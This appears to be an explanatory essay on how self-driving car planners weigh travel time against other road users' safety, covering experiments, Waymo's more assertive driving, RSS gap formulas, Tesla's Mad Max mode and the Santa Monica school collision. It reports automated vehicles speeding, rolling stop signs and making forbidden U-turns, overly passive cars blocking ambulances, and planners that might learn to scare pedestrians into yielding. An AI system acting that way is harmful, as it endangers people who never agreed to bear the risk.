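In their experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a safety operator on board. To rule out injuries, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace. They slowed the participants by about the same proportion, telling them to step on every floor tile. The analysis covers 572 data points at which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, and the pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of them. The closer pedestrians came to the meeting point, the more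 likely they were to have yielded, roughly as the model predicts.

The participants behaved as if getting in each other's way was only as bad as losing three seconds, although Soni and Fox would expect people to value a real traffic collision at millions. The vehicle could hardly have hurt anyone, the participants knew that the operator would intervene, and the three-second figure covers both physical contact and mere discomfort.

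The operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction, because people who were sure the vehicle would stop pushed ahead. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields, so it cannot show how much the threat reduced delay.

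### How much another driver's time counts

A planner that sometimes yields and sometimes goes needs a way to weigh other people's interests against its own passengers'. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed one from psychology. Social value orientation expresses as an angle how much someone cares about another person's outcome compared with their own. The car chooses the action that maximises

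cos(angle) × own benefit + sin(angle) × other's benefit

At 0° only the car's own benefit counts, at 45° its benefit and the other driver's count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss.

If a merge saves the car 3 seconds and delays the driver behind by 4, merging scores 3 × cos(angle) − 4 × sin(angle) and waiting scores zero.

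| Angle | Value of one second of the other driver's time, in seconds of the car's own | Score for merging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 3.0 | The car merges |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.6 | The car merges |
| About 37° | 0.75 | 0 | A tie |
| 45° | 1 | −0.7 | The car waits |
| 90° | Only the other's time counts | −4.0 | The car waits |

The car merges only if its angle is below about 37°, where the tangent is 3/4. The tangent is thus an implied exchange rate between two people's time. A car at 90° would never merge if doing so delayed anyone else by even a fraction of a second, so too much altruism can leave it stuck, just as a bad prediction can.

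The result also depends on who counts as "other", because yielding to one driver can delay everyone behind the merging car. Suppose five cars are queuing behind it, and each loses 3 seconds if the merging car waits. Merging now saves the people in the queue a total of 15 seconds and delays the driver who has to slow down by 4, so even a completely altruistic car would merge.

Schwarting and colleagues mainly used the angle to predict human drivers. Their software tries different angles for a nearby driver and keeps the one that best explains how that driver has moved so far. On 92 recorded merges from a Los Angeles motorway, this cut the error in predicted positions by 25% compared with a model in which drivers ignore each other. Assuming everyone was selfish cut it by only 5%. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane.

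These results show that the angle helps describe human drivers, but they give no reason to prefer one angle for the car. Schwarting and colleagues think a prosocial setting may be desirable, but also say that the user could set the angle, or that the car could become more competitive when it merges, as human drivers do. If the car copied this human pattern, it would give other people's time the least weight when it needs them to make room.

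*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), a later simulation study, reports that traffic as a whole does best when the angle is between purely selfish and purely altruistic. That result depends on how the researchers add up the interests of everyone on the road, which is a value judgement.

Dividing benefits into "mine" and "theirs" is also difficult. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) objects that some benefits are shared, as when two cars avoid a collision. At a crossing, the pedestrian benefits far more than the car from avoiding a crash, because a crash that dents the car can kill the pedestrian. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the formula to pedestrians and allows only angles from 0° to 90°, so it never counts a pedestrian's loss as a benefit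 to the car. But near 0° the formula still gives the pedestrian's interests almost no weight.

### Planning to change what people do

A planner that can predict how people respond to the car can also choose a manoeuvre to bring about a particular response. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), self-driving cars learn to influence human drivers to improve the outcome for the group. For example, a car might slow down to open a gap for a merging vehicle. This forces the driver behind it to slow down too, losing time for someone else's benefit without having a say in it.

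A car's influence on pedestrians is more troubling when it works through fear. In the encounters that *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) analysed, pedestrians gave way more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within five metres and had started the encounter at more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h). They were also more likely to give way if the vehicle was accelerating at close range. A planner trained only to save time without hitting anyone could learn that accelerating towards people makes them give way.

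Such a planner would rate the outcome as equally successful whether a pedestrian had waved the car through or jumped back in alarm. Designers have to add a penalty for frightening people or a rule against accelerating towards them to make the planner treat the two cases differently.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's robotaxis were long known for being too polite. At a stop sign they would let another car go first even if both had arrived together. In 2025 the company made them more assertive. Waymo's Chris Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

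David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, had given a different reason a few months earlier. He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect. The specialists who drive the cars to train them had two goals, to obey every traffic law and to get passengers to their destination in a reasonable time. "We imagined that it might be kind of a trade-off," Margines said, but "it wasn't that at all," according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*.

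Reports of the new style come from people who happened to see it.

| What the car did | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Began rolling at a crossing before a pedestrian had reached the other side | William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, and a newspaper reporter, both riding in the car |
| Accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front | The pedestrian, Marc Schreiber |
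| Went through a multilane four-way stop alongside the car next to it, without waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling | Bindley, who names no witness |
| Changed lanes in a tunnel, in step with another Waymo | Sophia Yen, who was driving behind them |
| Made a U-turn in San Bruno where a sign forbade it | Two police officers |
| Slowed at a stop sign without stopping | A San Francisco resident, who had heard it from a friend |

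The U-turn is the best-documented incident. One night in September 2025, officers looking for drunk drivers had just been discussing how human the Waymos were becoming when one made a U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's loudspeaker. California law did not yet allow the officers to ticket a car with no driver. The stop-sign story has the weakest evidence, and Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

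None of these reports can show how often the cars behave this way, or how much that changed in 2025. Some complaints also predate the new style. Slashdot's *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks?* summarises an earlier report by the journalist Geoffrey Fowler about Waymos at a pedestrian crossing. Waymo would not admit that its cars had broken any law, but acknowledged that they could deal better with pedestrians. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools. A fleet can have both faults, and making it more assertive everywhere would correct the excess caution but worsen the aggression.

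Opinions of the change depended partly on whether people were passengers, pedestrians or other drivers. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown but now thinks they handle it as well as an Uber driver, if not better. Schreiber, who was on foot, preferred them when they followed the law strictly. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident who rolls through stop signs herself, does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust the cars to judge when rolling through would be safe. Riggs, who has studied Waymos since their early days, described "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness", but his description is not evidence that the change is safe.

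Margines said the company's data showed that the new behaviour had made the cars safer, but SFist, which reported this, had not seen the data. Waymo's published safety figures compare its cars with human drivers, but measuring the effect of assertiveness would require comparing the cars' newer software with earlier versions on similar streets.

### When waiting blocks an ambulance

Ludwick's complaint about passive cars is an old one in San Francisco. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a social media post about six cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, that stood at a junction for 20 minutes and stopped traffic. Such cars delay both their passengers and other drivers, who never chose to take part.

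In a speech at its *National AV Safety Forum*, NHTSA described cars that stop in their lane for no apparent reason as "odd and annoying", and distinguished this from "genuinely unsafe" behaviour. But stopping in the lane can become unsafe when an ambulance is behind the car. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about their cars repeatedly interfering with emergency crews over the previous several months. The cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven straight into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

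The letter does not identify the companies responsible or give the number of incidents, so it cannot show how common the problem was. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions for which developers can be excused. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear developers' solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not deal with serious safety concerns.

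More assertiveness would help with only some of these failures. A car that stops in front of an ambulance because it cannot find a comfortable gap may need to push into the next lane, but greater assertiveness could make cars drive into fire scenes more often. In both cases, the car needs to recognise the emergency and then change who has priority. Changing priority in the wrong situation is also dangerous, as Waymo's school bus fault showed.

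These failures delay emergency crews and may harm their patients' health. A commentary for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising self-driving cars. Its author and Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, roads blocked by self-driving cars, and remote assistants with more requests than they can handle. In a widespread power cut, many cars may need help at once, and a more assertive driving policy does little for cars that are waiting for a remote assistant.

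### Is there really no trade-off?

Margines's claim is most plausible for a car that starts out much more timid than the drivers around it. If such a car hesitates on its turn at a four-way stop, the other drivers do not know whether to go, and two of them may start at once. Going promptly saves the passengers time and avoids the confusion. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of California crashes involving self-driving cars. In 57% of them, a human driver had hit the self-driving car from behind, often because the car did something the driver did not expect. The figure is from 2018 and does not prove that timidity causes crashes. A car that rarely hits anyone will have a high share of rear-end crashes because it has so few of other kinds.

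But taking one's own turn promptly is different from taking another driver's. The Waymo that went through the four-way stop out of turn was harder for cross traffic to predict, and few drivers expect an oncoming car to make a U-turn where a sign forbids it.

How predictable a car is also depends on who is predicting it. The driver behind expects the car to move off as soon as the crossing is nearly clear, and may run into it if it does not. A pedestrian on the crossing can most easily predict a car that always waits until they have reached the pavement. The conflict is explicit in Sequential Chicken, where the car gains time by leaving pedestrians unsure whether it will yield.

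A pedestrian's fright is also easy to overlook because, unlike passengers' journey times and collisions, it isn't automatically recorded in a company's data. Suppose a rolling start saves the passenger one second, and the pedestrian dislikes having a car roll towards them as much as losing three seconds, the figure from Soni and Fox's experiment. A car that weighs both people equally should then stay still. The figure is weak evidence about real streets because the vehicle in the experiment moved at a crawl, but leaving fright out of the calculation gives it a value of zero.

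Waymo's managers disagree about this. Six months after Margines's remarks, Ludwick told Bindley that the cars' common-sense decisions do involve trade-offs. Both statements could be true if the first adjustments improved everything at once and later ones did not. Waymo could test this by comparing each software release with the previous one. If drivers behind its cars brake hard less often, and pedestrians do not stop or step back more often, Margines is right about that release. If pedestrians do step back more often, the release saved passengers time partly by delaying pedestrians.

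## Speed and safety distance

A self-driving car trades time against safety even when it isn't negotiating with other road users. Driving slower and staying farther from the car in front both give it more room if another driver brakes or a pedestrian steps out, but they also make the trip take longer. A planner therefore needs some rule for how much room is enough.

### A formula for the gap

The best-known rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by test mileage. They estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours and assume that society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that a car meets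 this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the planning software.

RSS instead turns the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, into rules that software can check. No car can rule out every crash, because another driver can always run into it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes one. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where its view is limited. If someone else is about to cause a crash, the car must avoid it if it can do so without causing another.

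To avoid hitting the car ahead, a self-driving car needs a gap long enough for the worst case. In that case, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The self-driving car takes a moment to start braking, and may even be accelerating until then.

minimum gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The following car accelerates at a rate of at most a during the response time, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

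Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (45 mph). The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and the car ahead brakes at 8. The following car travels 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, and is then doing 21 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 55 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 40 metres. If the designers assume that the following car will brake at 6, the minimum gap shrinks to 22 metres.

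If cars are five metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,700 with the shorter one. But if a car keeping the shorter, 22-metre gap can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, it could hit the stopped car ahead at up to about 27 mph.

The safe gap also depends on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. If it might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the two gaps grow to about 45 and 27 metres. If the designers set no limit, the following car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow traffic to flow normally. They describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values.

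RSS comes with a proof that there will be no collisions if everyone on the road follows its rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how a theorem-proving program was used to check part of the model, confirming that a car keeping these following distances avoids collisions. Both proofs depend on the model's assumptions. If the driver ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, the following car may hit them even though it has kept to the rules.

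### What it is reasonable to expect of others

The word "reasonable" in the duty of care leaves room for value judgements, and several of those made in RSS favour keeping traffic moving. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway at 30 metres per second, and a third car has stopped further ahead, out of sight. If the middle car swerves round the stopped one at the last moment, the following car needs 45 metres to stop, even when braking very hard. To avoid a crash, it would have to stay 45 metres behind every car it follows, and drivers commonly keep much less. RSS therefore allows a shorter gap, on the assumption that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption fails, the following car may hit the stopped one without breaking any RSS rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it may then be unclear who is responsible.

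Under RSS, how a car must treat pedestrians depends on the road. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. At a crossing where the pedestrian's light is red, a car with a green light may pass someone on the pavement at normal speed, on the assumption that they will stay there. If the person steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop. If they step out too late for it to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

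Even for a person standing still in a residential street, the safe distance depends on assumptions about how they might move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a person who might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then slow down at the same rate, covering 50 centimetres. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person. If the person takes a full second to respond, they cover two metres. Half a second may be a better assumption for an attentive adult than for a child chasing a ball.

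*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions. It treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. The same formula could therefore use different parameter values in different countries.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2022), sets out a minimum list of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. *Overview of P2846* (2022), an IEEE presentation about the project, includes the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to "jump laterally into the road at moment's notice". The standard lets developers decide how extreme such behaviour might be. It doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, and it doesn't guarantee that a car is safe.

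IEEE has since added to the 2846 standard. A companion document, IEEE 3321, is a recommended practice that describes how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation changes, and check them against the safety model's resulting behavior (IEEE, 2024). An amendment, 2846a, covers lane changes and more types of road user. The approved draft went on sale in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer, according to an IEEE status report (IEEE, 2026).

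Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide what drivers may assume, but regulators have little role in this standard. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Uber and Nvidia. Government agencies occasionally attend as observers. The companies know the most about how their cars behave, but they also benefit when a standard allows shorter gaps and higher speeds.

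### A child steps out

Following distance protects people in cars, but the car's speed matters more for people on foot. Suppose a child steps into the road 14 metres ahead of a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, the car stops before reaching the child. At 50 km/h, it hits the child at about 32 km/h.

| Speed | What happens | Time per kilometre |
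|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Stops 4.5 metres short of the child | 112 seconds |
| 25 mph | Stops 0.6 metres short | 89 seconds |
| 30 mph | Hits the child at about 18 mph | 75 seconds |
| 35 mph | Hits the child at about 27 mph | 64 seconds |

An extra 5 mph can turn a near miss into an 18 mph collision. The faster car travels further before it starts braking, and its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. It also hits the obstacle before reaching the last few metres of braking, where a car loses most of its speed.

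Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used data from American crashes in the 1990s to estimate the risk to pedestrians hit by cars. The average risk of severe injury was 10% at an impact speed of 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. The average risk of death was 10% at 23 mph and 25% at 32 mph. Older people were at greater risk. Cars have since changed in size and shape, so the exact percentages may be different now, but the risk clearly rises fast over the range of speeds that cars use in towns.

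Driving a kilometre at 25 mph takes 15 seconds longer than at 30 mph. At the left-turn example's rate of 600 million seconds of waiting per serious crash avoided, saving those 15 seconds is worthwhile only if it adds less than one in 40 million to the chance of a serious crash. Suppose one in ten collisions at 18 mph causes a severe injury. Driving at 30 mph is then justified only if a child steps out at about this distance less than once in four million kilometres. That might be true on a road with a fence along the pavement, but it is much less likely outside a school at half past eight in the morning.

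### Places the car can't see

The example gives the car 14 metres in which to stop, but a child who comes out from between parked cars may appear much closer. If d is the shortest distance at which someone might appear, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time is

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

With the same response time and braking as before, a car can stop within 14 metres from about 26 mph, within six metres from about 15 mph and within three metres from only 9 mph. A car that always drove slowly enough to stop for a child three metres ahead would take more than four minutes per kilometre on any street with parked cars.

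Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a driver who says "but I couldn't see him" is often told they should have been more careful. But the researchers reject requiring a car to assume that something is approaching from every hidden place at any possible speed, because the car could then never pull out past a building that blocked its view. RSS therefore limits how fast the car must assume hidden road users are moving. For example, the car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not run out in front of it.

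That assumption is striking in a model meant to define care, but designers can change it. The limits on hidden movement may depend on the place, who has priority there and other conditions. A map could mark the streets around a school as places where a hidden child might run, and the car would then slow down for gaps between parked cars that it would pass without slowing elsewhere. Someone still has to decide how far from the school this applies, and at what times of day.

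A cost function can make the car slow down without guaranteeing that it could stop in time. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), for example, uses a penalty for hidden dangers that grows with the square of the car's speed. The safety of a child hidden from view then depends on the penalty's weight and on the software's estimate of how likely it is that someone is there.

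### Should a car keep up with speeding traffic?

On many roads most drivers exceed the speed limit. A self-driving car that keeps to it becomes an obstacle, and other drivers may tailgate it or change lanes to get past. Suppose the limit on a motorway is 65 mph and 1,000 cars an hour pass a given point at 75 mph. About 130 of them will overtake a car doing 65 each hour, and each driver has to notice it and get round it. A car that matches their speed avoids these encounters.

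The classic evidence for this argument is David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways. Solomon found that drivers near the average speed had the lowest crash rate, and that the rate rose for drivers who went much faster or slower. But some of the slow cars in such data were slowing down to turn or had just pulled out, which is dangerous for reasons other than a low cruising speed. Solomon also relied partly on drivers' and police officers' estimates of how fast the crashed cars had been going.

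Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide avoided some of these problems in 1997. They reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes on roads with a 60 km/h limit and compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places. They left out cars that were turning or pulling out. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit, and they found no sign that driving below the limit was more dangerous.

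These findings weaken the case for speeding to keep up with other traffic, especially in towns. Even where speed differences do cause crashes, keeping up has drawbacks. A car doing 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than at 65 and needs about 20 metres more to stop, assuming the same response time and braking as before. The higher speed saves about 74 seconds every ten miles.

The speed a manufacturer chooses for a large fleet can also affect how fast everyone else drives. One car that slows down hardly changes what other drivers do, but thousands of cars that keep to the limit might, particularly on single-lane roads where drivers behind them can't overtake. If they all match speeding traffic instead, they make speeding the norm for other drivers too.

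The argument for matching the speed of traffic is strongest on a motorway, where nearly everyone a car might hit is moving at a similar speed in the same direction. It is weak on a street with pedestrians, because speeding up to match the car in front increases the speed difference between the self-driving car and anyone crossing the road, even if it reduces the difference between the two cars.

### Mad Max

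Tesla's driving profiles let the driver make part of this choice. In October 2025, the company introduced a profile called Mad Max. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla said it offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, previously the fastest profile. More than two years earlier, Tesla had issued a recall that partly concerned how FSD handled speed limits.

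Drivers soon reported that cars in this mode exceeded speed limits and rolled through stop signs, which Tesla had agreed to prevent in 2022. Reuters reported that NHTSA then asked Tesla for more information. Tesla did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. It reposted a social media post that praised the mode for weaving through traffic at an incredible pace and added, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

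The trade-off is much more explicit in the post than it would be in a cost function. A passenger who is late gains more from each minute saved, so it can make sense for them to accept more risk to themselves. But a cyclist in the next lane faces the same extra danger whether or not the passenger is late.

Keeping up with traffic is also a weak defense of the mode, because a car that weaves past others at higher speed creates the speed differences that matching traffic is supposed to avoid. A profile that followed the surrounding cars at 75 mph would more plausibly reduce conflict, though it would break the same law.

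The reports don't show how often Mad Max exceeds the limit, or by how much, and some of the speeding may not be deliberate. In September 2026 a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). A car that misreads a 30 mph limit as 50 mph will speed even in the gentlest profile.

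### Robotaxis in school zones

The petition that NHTSA received in September 2026 covers Tesla's Model Y robotaxis and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, neither of which has a driver to correct it. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and knows of no crashes or injuries connected with the complaint. Its review of the petition, DP26010, is not yet an investigation of the cars.

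Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, because federal rules give it 120 days. Lambert also notes that videos from the robotaxis' launch in Austin in June 2025 had already shown them speeding.

Three videos are weak evidence about how a whole fleet drives. The lack of crashes doesn't do much to show that the speeding is harmless either, because collisions with children are rare even when drivers speed past schools, and a fleet of this size could run for a long time without one. Lambert also suspects that many of the 1,000 vehicles aren't yet carrying passengers.

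Assuming the same response time and braking as before, a car doing 20 mph can stop for a child who steps out 9.5 metres ahead. At 30 mph, the same car would hit the child at about 26 mph. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph through a 300-metre school zone adds 11 seconds to the trip. Many school-zone limits apply only when children are most likely to be about, so lawmakers have already tried to confine the delay to the hours when slowing down is most useful.

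### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school security camera.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and went round its front. She then ran across the road from behind a large Chevrolet SUV ahead of it in the queue. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital.

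Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That estimate is plausible, but it depends on a small difference in timing. If the car and a human driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake only two metres later. At 17 mph, a car covers two metres in about a quarter of a second. Waymo's post doesn't give the response time or braking used to model the human driver, so readers can't check whether a quarter of a second is a fair difference.

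The comparison also appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it tests their reactions but not their choice of approach speed. The car's choice of speed probably protected the girl more than its reactions did. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, and a car travelling at that speed that reacted and braked exactly as the Waymo did would have hit her at 19 mph or more.

But the same reasoning suggests that a slightly slower car would not have hit her. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. If a car brakes equally hard, the distance it needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6²), as the Waymo did, and 225 for stopping from 15 mph (15²), so the Waymo could have stopped from 15 mph in the same distance. This assumes that the car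 would have been in the same place when she appeared. In reality, a slower car would have reached that spot later, and she might already have been across or might have run into its side.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation on 28 January, focuses on how the car drove before it hit the child. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and other vulnerable people nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to the posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

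The two agencies describe the scene differently, which affects how foreseeable the danger was. NHTSA, writing five days after the crash, said the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later said she had climbed out of a car in a queue next to a school. A parked SUV may or may not hide someone, but a line of cars outside a school in the morning probably contains children who are about to get out. Police told Axios that she had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). That may matter for legal blame, but children often do this, so a careful planner should account for it.

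If Waymo used RSS in its original form, the car could have driven as if no hidden child would run out, and it would have done nothing wrong by that standard. NHTSA's question implies a stricter standard near schools. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had announced a cause by the autumn, and in November 2026 Claims Journal still reported no outcome of NHTSA's investigation.

People drew opposite conclusions from the crash. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets says that distracted and speeding human drivers are the most persistent threat to children, and that more Waymos and better street design would make the streets safer. California leaders of the Teamsters union, who also object to robotaxis as a threat to drivers' jobs, want the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

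Both sides are arguing about whether Waymo should be on the road, but its cars could also drive more slowly near schools. At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would have taken less than two seconds longer to cover the next hundred metres, and it had no passenger to delay.

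## How a car's path divides risk among road users

Slowing down near a school makes almost everyone there safer but makes the trip longer, whereas steering can shift risk from one road user to another. A car that moves half a metre to the left gives a cyclist on its right more room but comes closer to whatever is on its left. Its position in the lane therefore always divides risk among the people nearby, even if the engineers only meant to keep it between the lines.

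### A cyclist on one side and a truck on the other

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger has a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left. The car can stay in the centre of its lane or shift towards the truck. The invented figures below give each person's risk as the expected number of serious harms per million such passes. The truck driver's risk is close to zero either way.

| Position | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Largest individual risk | Gap between the two |
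|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Shifted towards the truck | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Staying in the centre results in less total harm than moving over (2.2 against 2.3), but moving over reduces the largest risk to any one person from 2.0 to 1.8. Two cars with the same sensors and estimates of the danger can therefore choose differently if one minimises total harm and the other minimises the largest individual risk.

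If a fleet makes 100 million such passes a year, the centre position leads to 200 serious harms among cyclists and 20 among passengers, while the shifted position leads to 50 among cyclists and 180 among passengers. The statistical trolley argument is about these yearly totals.

The car could also drop back until the truck has gone, which would lower the risk to both people but delay the trip by a few seconds. So someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable to reduce a risk before deciding how to divide what remains.

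### Driving as risk management

Goodall (2016) argues in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that cars should handle such choices the way safety experts handle floods or radiation. The software would calculate an expected value for each option from the magnitude and probability of every bad event that could follow, as in Keeling's formula.

Goodall's example comes from a Google patent. A self-driving car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view but expose it to other dangers. The patent scores each danger by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. A collision from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, which gives 3 points. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives 1 point. All the collisions and losses of sensor information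 that the patent lists total 8 points. If the car needs to turn right at the light, moving left also interferes with its route, which adds another 50 points.

In this table, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as disrupting 2,000 right turns. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples and that Google may never have used them. But any system of this kind contains such ratios. Goodall also cites the values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015 for judging safety projects, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a person's travel time. These values imply that preventing one death is worth about 81 years of travel time.

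Goodall likes the method because investigators can retrace the car's calculation after a crash, and because it always recommends some action. He contrasts it with Gerdes and Thornton's ranked constraints, which put avoiding collisions with other vehicles ahead of avoiding collisions with objects. A car that follows such a ranking might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, even if braking would make the collision slow and fairly harmless.

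His main worry is fairness. Another Google patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car to make a severe crash less likely. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been asked.

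For such cases, Goodall recommends a list of questions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Do the people exposed to a risk benefit from it? Do they know about it and have a say in it? Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? In the lane example, the cyclist gains nothing from the trip and cannot know which rule the car follows, while the company that chose the rule earns the fare.

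### Five principles

Adding up risks as Goodall describes amounts to a principle of least total harm. Its weakness is that it can put more risk on people who get nothing in return, because it counts only the total and not who bears the harm. Its defenders can reply that most people are passengers on some days and cyclists or pedestrians on others, so over a lifetime nearly everyone is safer if the total is as low as possible. This reply is less convincing for someone who cycles to work every day and never takes a robotaxi.

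Priority for the worst-off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, favours the person who would fare worst. Critics object that it ignores how many other people bear added risk. With four passengers in the car instead of one, shifting towards the truck raises the total risk from 2.8 to 7.7, yet the rule still requires the shift. Supporters can answer that people bear risks individually. Each passenger would bear 1.8, less than the 2.0 the cyclist would otherwise bear, so no passenger has as strong a complaint as the cyclist. It is less clear whether this answer is satisfactory for a bus with 40 passengers.

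Under a third principle, the car should keep people's risks as equal as possible. Used alone, this principle would absurdly favor a position that exposed both the cyclist and the passenger to a risk of 2.0, which is perfectly equal but worse than either option in the table. Defenders usually reply that equality should count only alongside total risk, as a safeguard against concentrating danger on a few people.

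Weighting risk by responsibility shifts it towards those who create the danger. The cyclist brings very little danger to the road and the car brings a lot, which is a reason to give the passenger's risk less weight. In the example, a discount of just over 6% is enough to make the car move over. But if the cyclist is riding at night without lights and the software halves the weight of the cyclist's risk, the car stays in the centre. Software can detect what people do but not why, so it can't tell whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is careless or fleeing an attacker. A designer can limit the harm from such errors by keeping the discount small, so that a misjudged person still gets most of the normal protection.

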